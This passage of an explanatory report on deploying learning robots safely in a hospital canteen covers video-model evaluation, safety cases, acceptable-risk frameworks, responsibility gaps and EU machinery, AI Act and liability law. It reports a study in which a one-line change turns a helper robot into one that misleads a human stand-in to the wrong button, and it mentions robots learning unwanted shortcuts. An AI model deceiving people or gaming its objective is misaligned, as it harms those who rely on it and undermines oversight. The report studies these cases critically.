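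A proof also covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. Engineers could prove that the robot never drives while its emergency stop is pressed, but it could still drive off while a patient is leaning on it and make the patient fall.

### Predicting behaviour with a video model

Ordinary simulators simulate soup, napkins and people poorly because engineers have to model each of them by hand. A video model, which learns from many recordings how scenes usually change, can generate scenes containing them instead. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used Google DeepMind's Veo 2 this way in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*.

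They first trained Veo further on robot recordings. Given the current images from a robot's four cameras and the robot's next movements, the model generates the images that should follow. The policy under test receives these images as if they were real and chooses its next movements, and the model uses those to generate the next images. After eight seconds of this, a person judges whether the robot succeeded.

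The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. They tested eight versions of a policy on five tabletop tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. In familiar scenes, the model ranked the eight versions accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

They also used an image editor to change the scenes, then built the changed scenes physically. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would reduce performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to handle the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and the ranking error was 0.06, where 0 is perfect. These figures are encouraging, but they come from one policy and only a handful of conditions, so they could partly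 be due to chance.

The method is useful for finding dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. In one generated scene, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop that still had a pair of scissors on it. When the team rebuilt the scenes with props, the real robot did the same things. The team presents these as examples and does not report how many predicted dangers failed to appear in reality or how many real ones the model missed.

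A hospital could use such a model to compare Sunday's new policy with last week's, and to look for unexpected harmful behavior before anyone encountered the robot. It couldn't use the model to estimate an injury rate, because the model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere and had trouble simulating contact between the gripper and small objects. The low success rates it predicts don't provide a safety margin either. If the generated robot fails to pick up the coffee pot and the real one succeeds, the video won't show a scald the real robot might cause. Each eight-second trial is also too short to show a robot clearing a table, and 1,600 of them add up to less than four hours.

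### Safety cases

Somebody has to combine all this evidence into a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the canteen, the main claim might be that 20 robots can clear tables at mealtimes without unacceptable risk. Engineers break this claim into smaller ones, such as "the robot stops before it hits a walking adult", and support each with evidence, such as braking tests and the proof about the stopping logic.

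A safety case also states its assumptions. If the braking claim assumes a dry floor, a reviewer can ask what happens when somebody mops it. The engineers then have to test on a wet floor, or the hospital has to keep the robots away until it dries. The main advantage of a safety case over a folder of test results is that a reader can see which result supports which claim and which claims have no support.

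*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports what regulators want from such a case. In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for workplace safety, nuclear sites, railways and aviation, met researchers and industry in Manchester. They discussed inspection robots working beside railway lines, in a radioactive room, under a pier, and in the air to look for fires.

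The participants wanted developers to start the safety case during early design, when changing the robot is still cheap. The safety case should compare several possible designs and reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It should cover the robot's normal work, its fallback modes and foreseeable misuse by operators, and include proof that people can intervene. Tests should also show that the safety system works independently of the AI.

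The groups' views on what autonomy changes depended on the setting. The railway group worried about trespassers, whom a human operator can often handle better than a robot can. The nuclear group wanted developers to make claims about autonomy only for the parts that are autonomous, to use proven technology for the other parts, and to add hardware that compensates for software errors. The underwater group wanted evidence that a robot doesn't get worse at a task it repeats many times.

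Abeywickrama and colleagues conclude that traditional testing is often inadequate for robots that learn. They propose standard templates for safety cases, which would save time and make it harder to forget a topic. But developers who use a template could also keep an assumption that doesn't hold in the new setting. For example, a safety argument written for a radioactive room that people seldom enter would need a lot of rewriting for a canteen.

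The workshop is a useful record of what regulators expect, but the participants had no results to compare, so it can't show that robots with an early safety case cause fewer accidents. Manufacturers write safety cases for robots they want to sell, so a hospital should have someone with no stake in the sale read the safety case and try to find flaws in it.

### Deciding which risks are acceptable

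A safety case supports the claim that a robot is "safe enough", but somebody still has to define "safe enough". Van Lier and colleagues address this in their framework for acceptable misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that departs from human values. They think minimising misalignment is the wrong goal for robots that keep learning.

They consider two ways to align a robot fully and reject both. The first is to build a robot that understands right and wrong for itself. Nobody knows how to do this, and such a robot might still develop values different from ours. The second is to give the robot a set of values to follow. Someone would then need the authority to choose them. A short list leaves too much open to interpretation, a long one contains conflicts, and people's values change. Engineers may also be unable to encode the values with all their exceptions.

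Better alignment can still be useful, and the framework includes plenty of it. Their stronger argument is that a closely aligned robot may still do something intolerable. Even if the canteen fleet behaves well in 99.99% of its clearings, it matters whether in the rest it drops a spoon or takes away someone's tablets.

They hold that misalignment is acceptable only if the residual risk meets three conditions. One is that the risk must be limited. To judge this, the hospital has to consider how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm can be undone, and whether small harms add up. One robot that delays a nurse by ten seconds hardly matters, but 20 robots that do it all day might.

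The risk must also be justified to the people who bear it. Even a small risk can be unfair if it falls entirely on patients while the hospital keeps the savings. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish accepted risks from acceptable ones, since people may put up with a risk only because they lack information or have no alternative. If patients eat beside the robots because there is nowhere else to eat, that doesn't show that the risk is fair.

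Finally, the judgement must be open to revision. Their example is playground equipment that was safe when built but now burns children in hotter summers. Similarly, the hospital might open a children's ward above the canteen where the robots work. Revision must also be possible in practice. If the hospital has dismissed the staff who used to clear the tables, it will find it hard to switch the robots off.

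### Release in four stages

The framework divides release into four stages, each of which has to bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level before the next begins.

| Stage | What people have to settle | Canteen example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Whether the robot is reliable, and whether its appearance gives a fair idea of its abilities | Remove decorative eyes that make people think it has seen them |
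| Context | Whether it suits this place and this role | Allow it to clear tables but not to serve patients who are fasting |
| Organisational | Which learned behaviours help the people there, and which have to go | Start with one row of tables and extend the area if things go well |
| Individual | What it may learn in someone's home | Let a former patient's robot learn only within the limits set in organisations |

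People use a robot's appearance to predict what it will do, so appearance matters in the system stage. Boston Dynamics' Atlas looks human, but its joints can turn in ways a person's can't, so someone standing nearby may misjudge where it can reach. The designer can change the body, restrict the movements or, if neither is possible, demonstrate the difference.

In the context stage, a group of experts and affected people lists what could go wrong. They can accept the robot, reject it, or accept it once the developers have reduced the risk. They may adapt the place to the robot, but only if the robot is the best option for the job and the change doesn't burden others. For example, a hospital shouldn't remove wheelchair spaces to give robots wider aisles. If the robot can't cope with the room as it is, it goes back to the system stage.

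Van Lier and colleagues model their approach to robots in private homes on pet ownership. Anyone may keep a hamster, but some animals require a licence, and the authorities can take away a dangerous one. Similarly, owners of specialised robots might need training, a monitoring team could remove a robot that malfunctions, and insurance could compensate anyone it hurts.

### Release as a social experiment

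Van Lier and colleagues treat the whole process as a social experiment, an idea they take from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Nobody can know in advance how a new technology will change people's lives, so society should introduce it in small, documented steps and be ready to change course or stop. Every release is an experiment to some extent, and running it as one is better and more honest than announcing that a learning robot is safe.

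No one has tested the framework itself. Van Lier and colleagues think it is workable, but they leave open who would oversee the stages and which laws would make companies follow them. A stage also provides limited evidence about rare harms. Suppose the hospital runs all 20 robots for 90 days without an injury before moving to the next stage. Those 18,000 hours of operation rule out only rates above one injury per 6,000 hours, or about one a month. A successful stage is good evidence about common problems such as blocked aisles, but to prevent scalds and stabbings the hospital still has to rely on lids, speed limits and grippers that can't hold a knife.

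The conditions also contain no numbers, so two hospitals could consider the same safety case, with one bruise expected a month and one burn in ten years, and reach opposite decisions in good faith. Van Lier and colleagues object to value alignment because it is unclear who has the authority to choose a robot's values. The same objection applies to the group that decides which risks are acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues could reply that this group decides about one robot in one place and can change its mind, so a mistake does less damage than a wrong value built into every robot. That is a fair reply, but it makes the choice of members very important, because a group of managers and engineers will probably tolerate more bruises than one that includes patients.

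Consent is the hardest problem. People who join a drug trial normally agree to it first and can leave, but a visitor who buys a sandwich in the canteen hasn't agreed to anything and may not know that the robots are still learning. The framework centres on the well-being of those affected and gives them a part in setting the norms, but it has no step at which a bystander can refuse to take part.

Asking everyone individually for consent would be impossible in a public room, and people don't usually demand it. Cities try out new junctions, for example, without having each pedestrian sign a form. A robot trial in a hospital canteen is different because the robot learns from the people it endangers, and patients often can't go elsewhere for lunch, while most pedestrians can take another street. The hospital could put up clear signs, keep part of the canteen free of robots with staff to serve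 it, and give a patients' council the power to stop the trial. These measures don't amount to individual consent, but the separate area would at least let people refuse without missing a meal.

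## What researchers and designers are responsible for

Researchers who have written ethical rules for robotics mostly say that when a robot harms someone, the people who design, sell and use robots should be held responsible, not the robot, even if nobody told it to do what it did. It is harder to decide which of these people should be responsible for behavior that the robot learned after delivery.

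### Rules for people instead of robots

In September 2010, two British research councils held a robotics retreat for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. The group wrote five principles, which went online in 2011 and later appeared in a journal article, *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017). The article rejects Asimov's laws because they instruct robots as if robots were people, whereas in real life designers and users have to follow the rules.

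| Principle, in short | What a designer has to do | Canteen example |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build robots mainly to harm people, except for national security | Keep weapons out of civil products | Sell no version with a stun gun for hospital security |
| People, not robots, are responsible, and robots should comply with the law | Weigh better performance against rights such as privacy | Delete footage of diners after a short time |
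| Robots are products and should be safe and secure | Follow standards, test, and protect against hacking | Finish the tests before the first lunch |
| Robots shouldn't deceive vulnerable users | Let people find out what the machine really is | A confused patient's family can look up what the robot does |
| People should be able to find out who is responsible for a robot | Make the responsible person traceable | A number on the base leads to a named manager |

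For the last principle, the group considered two models. Britain registers the keeper of every car but not the owner of every dog or cat. The group thought the car register suited robots better, because people harmed may want compensation as well as an end to the harm.

Bryson (2016) recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that officials feared the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, so the principles were partly meant to reassure people. But the researchers themselves added the point that robots are not responsible parties, because they worried that companies and governments could use a likeable machine to deflect blame.

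A year before the retreat, two American researchers had proposed replacing Asimov's laws with three of their own. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles, so a canteen robot should treat an order from kitchen staff differently from a child's. The third requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly. A designer would fail to meet that condition if a robot holding a bowl of soup left automatic mode and gave its supervisor half a second to take over.

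The same researchers reject the excuse that an accident was unpredictable. A designer may not know which disturbance will occur, but can be almost certain that some disturbance will, and should prepare for it. The researchers suggest that developers ask what a group of professional engineers would write about their robot after an accident.

Critics of the UK principles object that calling robots tools helps little with robots that learn. Unlike a drill, a canteen robot may have acquired a dozen new habits a year after it leaves the factory. Boden and colleagues mention learning only briefly, as a reason for designers to think ahead. Bryson holds that a manufacturer should have exactly as much responsibility for a robot working to specification as the maker of a car or a power tool. The comparison is convincing for brakes, but it doesn't settle who should have prevented a robot from leaning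 on chairs while delivering every plate, because that robot may well meet its specification.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers conclude that nobody can fairly answer for such a habit. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its name. He had worked as a programmer, and his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they could control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
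2. With an ordinary machine, the manual passes control from the maker to the user. A user who follows it answers for the results, and the maker answers if the machine doesn't behave as described.
3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on. Its maker can't predict what it will do in a particular case, and no manual can tell the user.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine closely enough to regain control, because it is too fast, has more information than the supervisor, or would cost too much to watch.
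5. Society won't give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Learning machines will sometimes cause harm that nobody can justly be held responsible for. In one of Matthias's examples, a robot pet discovers that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. The parents used the robot as intended, and the manufacturer never programmed it to gallop. The manufacturer can't eliminate such errors either, because a robot that learns by trial and error has to make some.

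In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asks who should stand trial. The programmers may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, and they couldn't control what it chose. The officer who sent it didn't choose the target either. Putting the machine on trial makes no sense, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be held responsible for what they do. He concludes that armies shouldn't use these weapons, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

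Sparrow's argument depends on a very strong kind of autonomy, in which the machine acts on reasons of its own. He accepts that a merely unpredictable weapon would be like long-range artillery, and that the officer who ordered the attack would remain responsible for shells that missed. A canteen robot is unpredictable in this ordinary way, so on this part of Sparrow's account, the people who put it to work would still be responsible for what it does.

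### Replies to the argument

The most direct reply is that people can control whether they release an unpredictable machine. A drunk driver can't predict whether he will hit anyone, but he is to blame for driving. Similarly, the hospital can't predict when one of its learning robots will next do something harmful, but it can expect this to happen three or four times a year. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee how a machine will behave in any one case, but people can judge that a risk is too high without such a guarantee.

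The case for holding designers responsible is weaker when nobody could reasonably have foreseen the kind of harm. If the designers analysed the hazards, limited what the robots could learn and tested each update, and a robot still injured someone in a new way, it would be unfair to blame the designers.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that such a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias himself describes accidents that are nobody's fault and whose cost society bears, such as a remotely driven Mars rover falling into a hole in a sandstorm. The remaining gap is therefore much smaller than he suggests, and insurance can at least compensate the victims.

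Another reply to Sparrow, made by Schulzke in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, is to divide responsibility among people in the military chain of command. In the canteen, the engineer who chose the reward, the manager who extended the robots' area and whoever approved Sunday's update may each have been a little careless. But a hospital and its supplier have no common chain of command, so each can blame the other unless they agree beforehand who decides what. Sharing responsibility also doesn't help if everyone was careful, because then nobody is to blame.

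Kate Darling, a researcher in robot ethics, argues in *The New Breed* (2021) that people have long dealt with a similar problem with animals. An ox or a dog makes its own decisions, but societies have worked out when its owner must pay for damage it causes. The comparison works well for keepers, who can choose where an animal goes and whether to muzzle it. It works less well for manufacturers, who have far more control over robots than breeders have over dogs and can change the behaviour of many robots overnight.

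In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) thinks it is a mistake to search for someone to blame. In his view, people hold others responsible to encourage better behaviour. Making designers pay for harm even if they took every precaution may therefore be useful, because it would give them a reason to build safer machines. This is a good way to settle who pays, but a scalded patient may also want an explanation and an apology. If only incentives mattered, it could even make sense to punish a blameless supervisor to keep the others alert, although Hooker's requirement to respect people's autonomy might rule that out.

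Later philosophers have separated several responsibility gaps that Matthias treated as one. Even when nobody deserves blame, someone can still owe the patient an explanation and the public an account of what happened, and be responsible for working to prevent a repeat. A designer can prepare for all of these responsibilities before the robot is released.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

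In practice, the danger is often that the wrong person gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish draws a comparison with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little real control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. After the Uber crash in Tempe, for example, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

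*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports a related bias. Participants judged hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When both had made a mistake, participants tended to blame the human more.

A supervisor in the canteen could easily end up in this position. If she answers 20 requests an hour and approves one that gives a patient's tablets to the wrong person, the record will show her name beside the decision. It probably won't show that the picture was blurred or that three other robots were waiting. Designers should check that anyone who will be held responsible for a decision has enough time, information and control to make it. If that isn't possible, someone else should make the decision.

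An override can help, but it also moves responsibility to the user. Wyss Center's *Who is responsible if a brain-controlled robot drops a baby?* (2017) reports the view that a person might be negligent in picking up a baby with a semi-autonomous robot that has no reliable override, but not in using it for something less risky. This seems right if the user knows the robot lacks one. But a manufacturer can't make the user responsible for every accident just by adding an override that nobody could use in time.

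### Different duties for different people

Researchers, manufacturers, integrators and users control different things, so they have different duties. An integrator is the company that adapts a robot to a particular place and task.

| Who | Main duties | Canteen example |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Limit experiments, publish failures and document unknowns | Let the robot practise moving chairs behind a barrier, and report every chair that fell |
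| Manufacturer | Foresee misuse, record data and fix problems after sale | Assume that somebody will stand on the base to reach a shelf |
| Integrator | Check the robot with this room, these loads and these people | Measure braking on the canteen's wet floor |
| User | Keep to the permitted uses, train staff and report incidents | Leave the sensors uncovered during the lunch rush |

Research robots may be unreliable, since researchers often build them to find out how they fail. Researchers are responsible for limiting how many people are exposed to a robot and for telling those people about the risks. Some have been careless about this. The team behind a robot car that crossed much of the United States in 1995 hadn't obtained all the necessary permits and was stopped in Kansas.

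Researchers are also responsible for how they describe their results. If a learned policy has worked only with empty cups and adult volunteers, the paper and the published code should make that clear. Otherwise, an integrator who reads that the robot succeeded in 98% of trials might use it to carry soup past children.

Designers can try to foresee misuse through an ethical risk assessment, in which a team tries to imagine what could go wrong, including harms to privacy and trust. Winfield, who helped write the UK principles, says this can lead a team to reject a function as too risky. He also warns that the process is subjective and will miss things if the team lacks imagination. In the canteen, the team might drop a plan for the robots to greet patients by name, because other diners would learn who was in hospital.

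Reporting failures is harder because it can embarrass an organisation while mostly benefiting others. If one hospital's robots learn to lean on chairs, every other hospital using the same model needs to know. In 2025, Winfield welcomed an AI conference's call for mandatory incident reporting, which he had lobbied for. Voluntary reporting would probably work less well, since companies with more to hide would have less reason to take part.

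Investigators also need data. In 2017, Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. For a canteen robot, it could store the sensor readings, the instruction, the planner's decision, the policy version and any command that a safety filter blocked. Ten 1 kB records a second would add up to 360 MB over a ten-hour day, which is cheap to store. Such records might have shown what caused the humanoid incidents of 2026, which news outlets could only guess at.

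Video takes much more space and also threatens patients' privacy, so the robot could keep only the minute before and after a collision or an emergency stop. Investigators should be able to read the recorder without the manufacturer's help, because the manufacturer may be responsible for the accident.

### Brains on Board

The Brains on Board project shows how a research team can turn general principles into commitments. UKRI's *Bringing natural intelligence to autonomous robot drones* describes it as a publicly funded, multi-university project to develop drones that learn as bees do. *Autonomous Visual Navigation* (Athanasoulias, 2022), a student dissertation on a simulated ant, reproduces the team's ethics statement, which responds to each of the five UK principles.

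The team admits that its drone controllers don't follow a simple set of rules. The controllers imitate a bee's brain, so nobody can just add privacy law or drone safety rules to them. The team therefore promises close human supervision and a manual "off" switch during research. For later applications, it adds a manual override and "virtual limits", such as keeping the drone a safe distance from people at all times. It also promises to protect the drones from hacking and to test product prototypes extensively.

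This approach is sensible because the protections don't depend on the bee-like controller working as intended. A designer of canteen robots could separate the protections from the controller in the same way. But the statement omits important details. A drone that loses power in the air will fall, so an "off" switch could injure the person it is meant to protect. A controlled landing would usually be safer. The virtual limits also work only if the drone can detect people reliably, and the team doesn't explain how it would.

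The Brains on Board team rules out any weapons research, but it also plans to publish its technology as open source. It recognises that others may reuse the technology and promises to do everything possible to discourage misuse, but once the code is public, the team can do little more than object. Boden and colleagues had already supported open-source software while wondering whether there should be limits on what roboticists publish. Brains on Board could have published the navigation research and held back the parts most useful for following a person, although that would have made its results harder for other scientists to check.

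### An ethical robot that is easy to corrupt

Designers could try to build ethics into a robot instead of limiting it from outside. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how easily someone could turn such a robot against people. They used two humanoid robots, each 60 cm tall. One stood in for a human and had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other had the answer and could help.

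About once a second, the helper considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action and gave each position a score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance from the wrong button. A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores more than 0.99. The helper then chose its action by one of three rules.

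| Version | What the helper maximised | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Pointed to the correct button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | The human's score with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the correct one |

Vanderelst and Winfield changed only one line of code between versions of the robot. It needed the same knowledge to help as to cheat, since in both cases it had to predict what the human would do. They conclude that engineers can't prevent misuse by building ethical robots, and that society also needs laws and regulation. They consider making each robot check its ethical rules with a secure server, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker.

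The experiment convincingly shows that such a change is possible, but not how often anyone would make it. It was also very simple. The stand-in for the human always followed the helper's advice, whereas a real person might become suspicious after losing twice. A large neural network has no single line of code that controls its values, though someone could still retrain it or give it different instructions.

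Hooker argues that a truly autonomous machine wouldn't reprogram itself to get round its ethics, because that would be unethical. Even if he is right, a person could still reprogram it. In the canteen, a robot that can tell which patients are frail could use that knowledge to give them more room or to push past them. Whoever can change its goals therefore has a heavy responsibility, and the hospital should restrict and record that access. Limits on speed and force that the main computer can't alter would still apply if somebody reversed the robot's goals.

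### How roboticists see their own responsibility

There is little systematic evidence on how roboticists see these duties. In the late 2010s, researchers on the EU-funded REELER project interviewed robot makers and people affected by their robots. They found that makers often treated ethics as mainly about safety, and worked more closely with other engineers, funders and buyers than with the people their robots would affect. A canteen robot designed this way might be physically safe but still replace staff whom nobody had consulted.

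Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*. Many felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their role or beyond their power to address. They built one component of a larger system and assumed people earlier or later in the chain would deal with its effects. These engineers weren't all roboticists, and interviews can't show how common the attitude is. But robots also combine parts from many suppliers, so the same could easily happen in robotics. For example, the company that trains the vision model may expect the integrator to test it on people in wheelchairs, while the integrator assumes the company has already done so.

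### Refusing to build weapons

Sometimes the responsible choice is to turn down a project or a customer. In October 2022, six companies, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, published an open letter against adding weapons to general-purpose robots. They promised not to arm their own robots or help others do so, to review customers' plans where possible, and to look for technical ways to reduce the risk. They didn't object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves.

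The pledge has limited reach. Ghost Robotics, which supplies armed forces, didn't sign, and other companies have mounted guns on its machines. In May 2024, during an exercise with Cambodia, Chinese soldiers displayed robot dogs that carried rifles and closely resembled Unitree's models. Unitree says it doesn't sell to the military. That may be true, since a buyer can resell a robot or attach a gun without telling the manufacturer.

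The pledge still makes it easier for a company that signed it to refuse an order, and the company's engineers can cite it if managers change their minds. But the signatories set no penalty for breaking it and appointed nobody to check compliance. Boston Dynamics has also supported a Massachusetts bill that would restrict armed robots and bind companies that never signed the pledge.

A manufacturer could remotely disable any robot it finds carrying a weapon. To do so, it would need to be able to shut down its customers' robots, including those in hospitals, and an intruder who gained access to the shutdown system could do the same.

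## What the law requires of those who build robots

European Union (EU) law imposes many product-safety duties on people who put a robot among the public, but few on those who build one for a laboratory. The Machinery Regulation covers how manufacturers design robots, the AI Act adds duties for some of the software, and the Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective robot hurts somebody. Several of these rules take effect between late 2026 and 2028, so a manufacturer has to check which ones will apply when it delivers a robot.

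| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited security flaws, under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 9 December 2026 | New liability rules, for products first supplied on or after this day |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for new AI requirements for machinery |

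### Where the research exemptions end

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories", as does the older directive that it replaces in January 2027. An arm built to study how robots learn to stack plates is therefore exempt while it is in the laboratory, but the exemption does not cover robots that clear tables in a working canteen, even if every diner knows that the work is research.

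A company that lends a hospital three prototypes has to comply with the law even if it calls the work a pilot, because the law covers commercial supply that is free. A hospital that builds robots and puts them into service for its own use counts as their manufacturer. Developers may show a non-compliant robot at a trade fair or demonstration if they post a visible sign that it doesn't comply and take adequate measures to protect people.

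The AI Act has two research exemptions. One covers AI that people develop and use solely for scientific research, so it doesn't apply to a robot that a company plans to sell. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. Neither exemption would cover a trial of such a robot in a canteen.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, opened a route for some of these trials in July 2026. Its Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery. The state must first adopt a framework and notify the European Commission, and the developer must agree a test plan with the authorities. Cross-references to an older article limit a test to six months, with one possible six-month extension, and require informed consent from the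 test's subjects. They omit the older article's condition that people can reverse the system's decisions, which nobody could meet for physical effects such as spilled soup.

The AI Act defines a subject as a person who participates in a test. It is unclear whether that includes a visitor who only came in to buy food. The trial must also comply with the Machinery Regulation, except where this would prevent the permitted testing. If the robot's AI isn't high-risk, Article 60a doesn't apply, and the robot must meet the Machinery Regulation in full before it is first used.

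### What manufacturers must build in from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation keeps the familiar order of removing hazards first, then guarding against them, then warning about the rest. It adds rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, which roughly means machines that learn. The control system must not make such a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning.

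These rules come close to setting a legal operating envelope. A canteen robot couldn't lawfully teach itself to exceed its speed limit or practise on the ward door. However, the manufacturer defines the task, and can define it broadly. If the manufacturer wrote "clear tables", a court might ask whether that includes moving chairs, but "keep the canteen tidy" would cover almost anything the robot learned to do there.

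The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the robot's behaviour. A manufacturer could argue that it had no duty to assess the risk of a robot leaning on occupied chairs, because leaning, unlike a better grip on greasy plates, is not an intended evolution. This argument would be weak, because the general duty to identify hazards still applies and robots are known to find unwanted shortcuts, but clearer wording in the law would have prevented it.

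Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. The robot must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of any change to its software, legitimate or not. Its controls must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks.

The rules on records cover less than the "ethical black box" that Winfield and Jirotka proposed. For learning machines, manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year. A log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years. If a planner mistakes a cup of tablets for rubbish while clearing a table, these rules may not require any record of the decision, because clearing a table is not a safety function. The records are also kept "exclusively" to show an authority that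 the machine complies.

The European Union tells designers to avoid monitoring that requires long periods of concentration, and to treat emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards. A manufacturer would therefore find it hard to justify relying on one person to watch 20 robots all day.

### Which robots an outsider has to check

Most manufacturers assess their own machines and declare them compliant. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, only six categories of product must have an independent assessment. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour to ensure safety functions, and machines that contain such systems.

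If the canteen robot detects people with an ordinary laser scanner and stops through a fixed controller, the manufacturer can normally assess the whole robot without an outside body, even if a foundation model decides what the robot picks up. If the manufacturer replaces the scanner with a camera system that keeps learning to recognise people, an independent body must assess that system, but not the rest of the robot. That body can examine the design, audit the company's quality controls or inspect each machine.

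This makes sense for collisions, since a mistake in the learned detector could disable the protection. It works less well for semantic safety. A robot that carries off someone's medicine may never need an independent assessment, because its planner isn't there to protect anyone. If the manufacturer adds a learned guard to recognise medicines, the guard may need one. This could tempt the manufacturer to leave the guard out, although the manufacturer would still have to reduce the risk in some other way.

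The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" either. A detector that keeps learning in the canteen clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a neural network that is trained at the factory and never changes afterwards does, and many robots will use such networks.

### How the Omnibus changed the AI Act's duties

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and the law requires an independent assessment of that product. The Act was originally going to apply its high-risk duties directly to machinery from 2 August 2027. The Omnibus moved machinery to a different list in the Act, so these duties will now apply to robot makers through the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

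The Commission must add new requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until they do, manufacturers of learning robots follow the Machinery Regulation as it stands, possibly for more than 18 months.

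In the meantime, manufacturers can show that high-risk AI meets the machinery rules by using technical standards written for the AI Act, once these exist. Before the final text appeared, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to follow the state of science, partly to avoid liability.

The list of duties to be carried over omits those in Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it. Without those duties, the hospital's obligations come mainly from workplace law, which protects kitchen staff better than visitors, and from the general law of negligence.

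A single set of rules for each machine is simpler, and a small manufacturer may comply better with one assessment than with two that overlap. But the change doesn't help with the planner that takes tablets. The new requirements will cover only high-risk AI, and AI in a robot that needs no independent assessment isn't classed as high-risk, so the planner would still be outside them after 2028.

### What counts as an acceptable risk

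Article 9 of the AI Act, which the Omnibus didn't change, requires the provider to judge that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is acceptable. It sets out much the same order of measures as the Machinery Regulation. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people.

The Machinery Regulation doesn't currently require the risk that remains in a product to be judged acceptable. Manufacturers must minimise the risks they can't eliminate. If a company has done everything feasible and its robot would still scald a patient every month, that duty doesn't clearly forbid the sale. Article 9 of the AI Act forbids it if somebody judges a monthly scald unacceptable.

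The article leaves the judgement about risk to the manufacturer and gives no numbers for making it. It also doesn't require the manufacturer to consult the people who bear the risk, although van Lier and colleagues consider consulting them essential. An authority can challenge the manufacturer's judgement later, but the robots may already be in use by then.

### Who pays when a robot hurts somebody

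The new liability rules come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). As originally worded, it covered products supplied after 9 December 2026, while the old directive covered only those supplied before that date, so neither would have covered a robot first supplied on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap by changing the start to "after 8 December".

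If the hospital receives 12 robots in November 2026 and eight in January 2027, the rights of a patient scalded by one of them will depend on which batch it came from. They will also depend on where she lives, because a directive binds private companies only through national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that all 27 member states must pass such laws by 9 December 2026, but Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* says many are making little progress.

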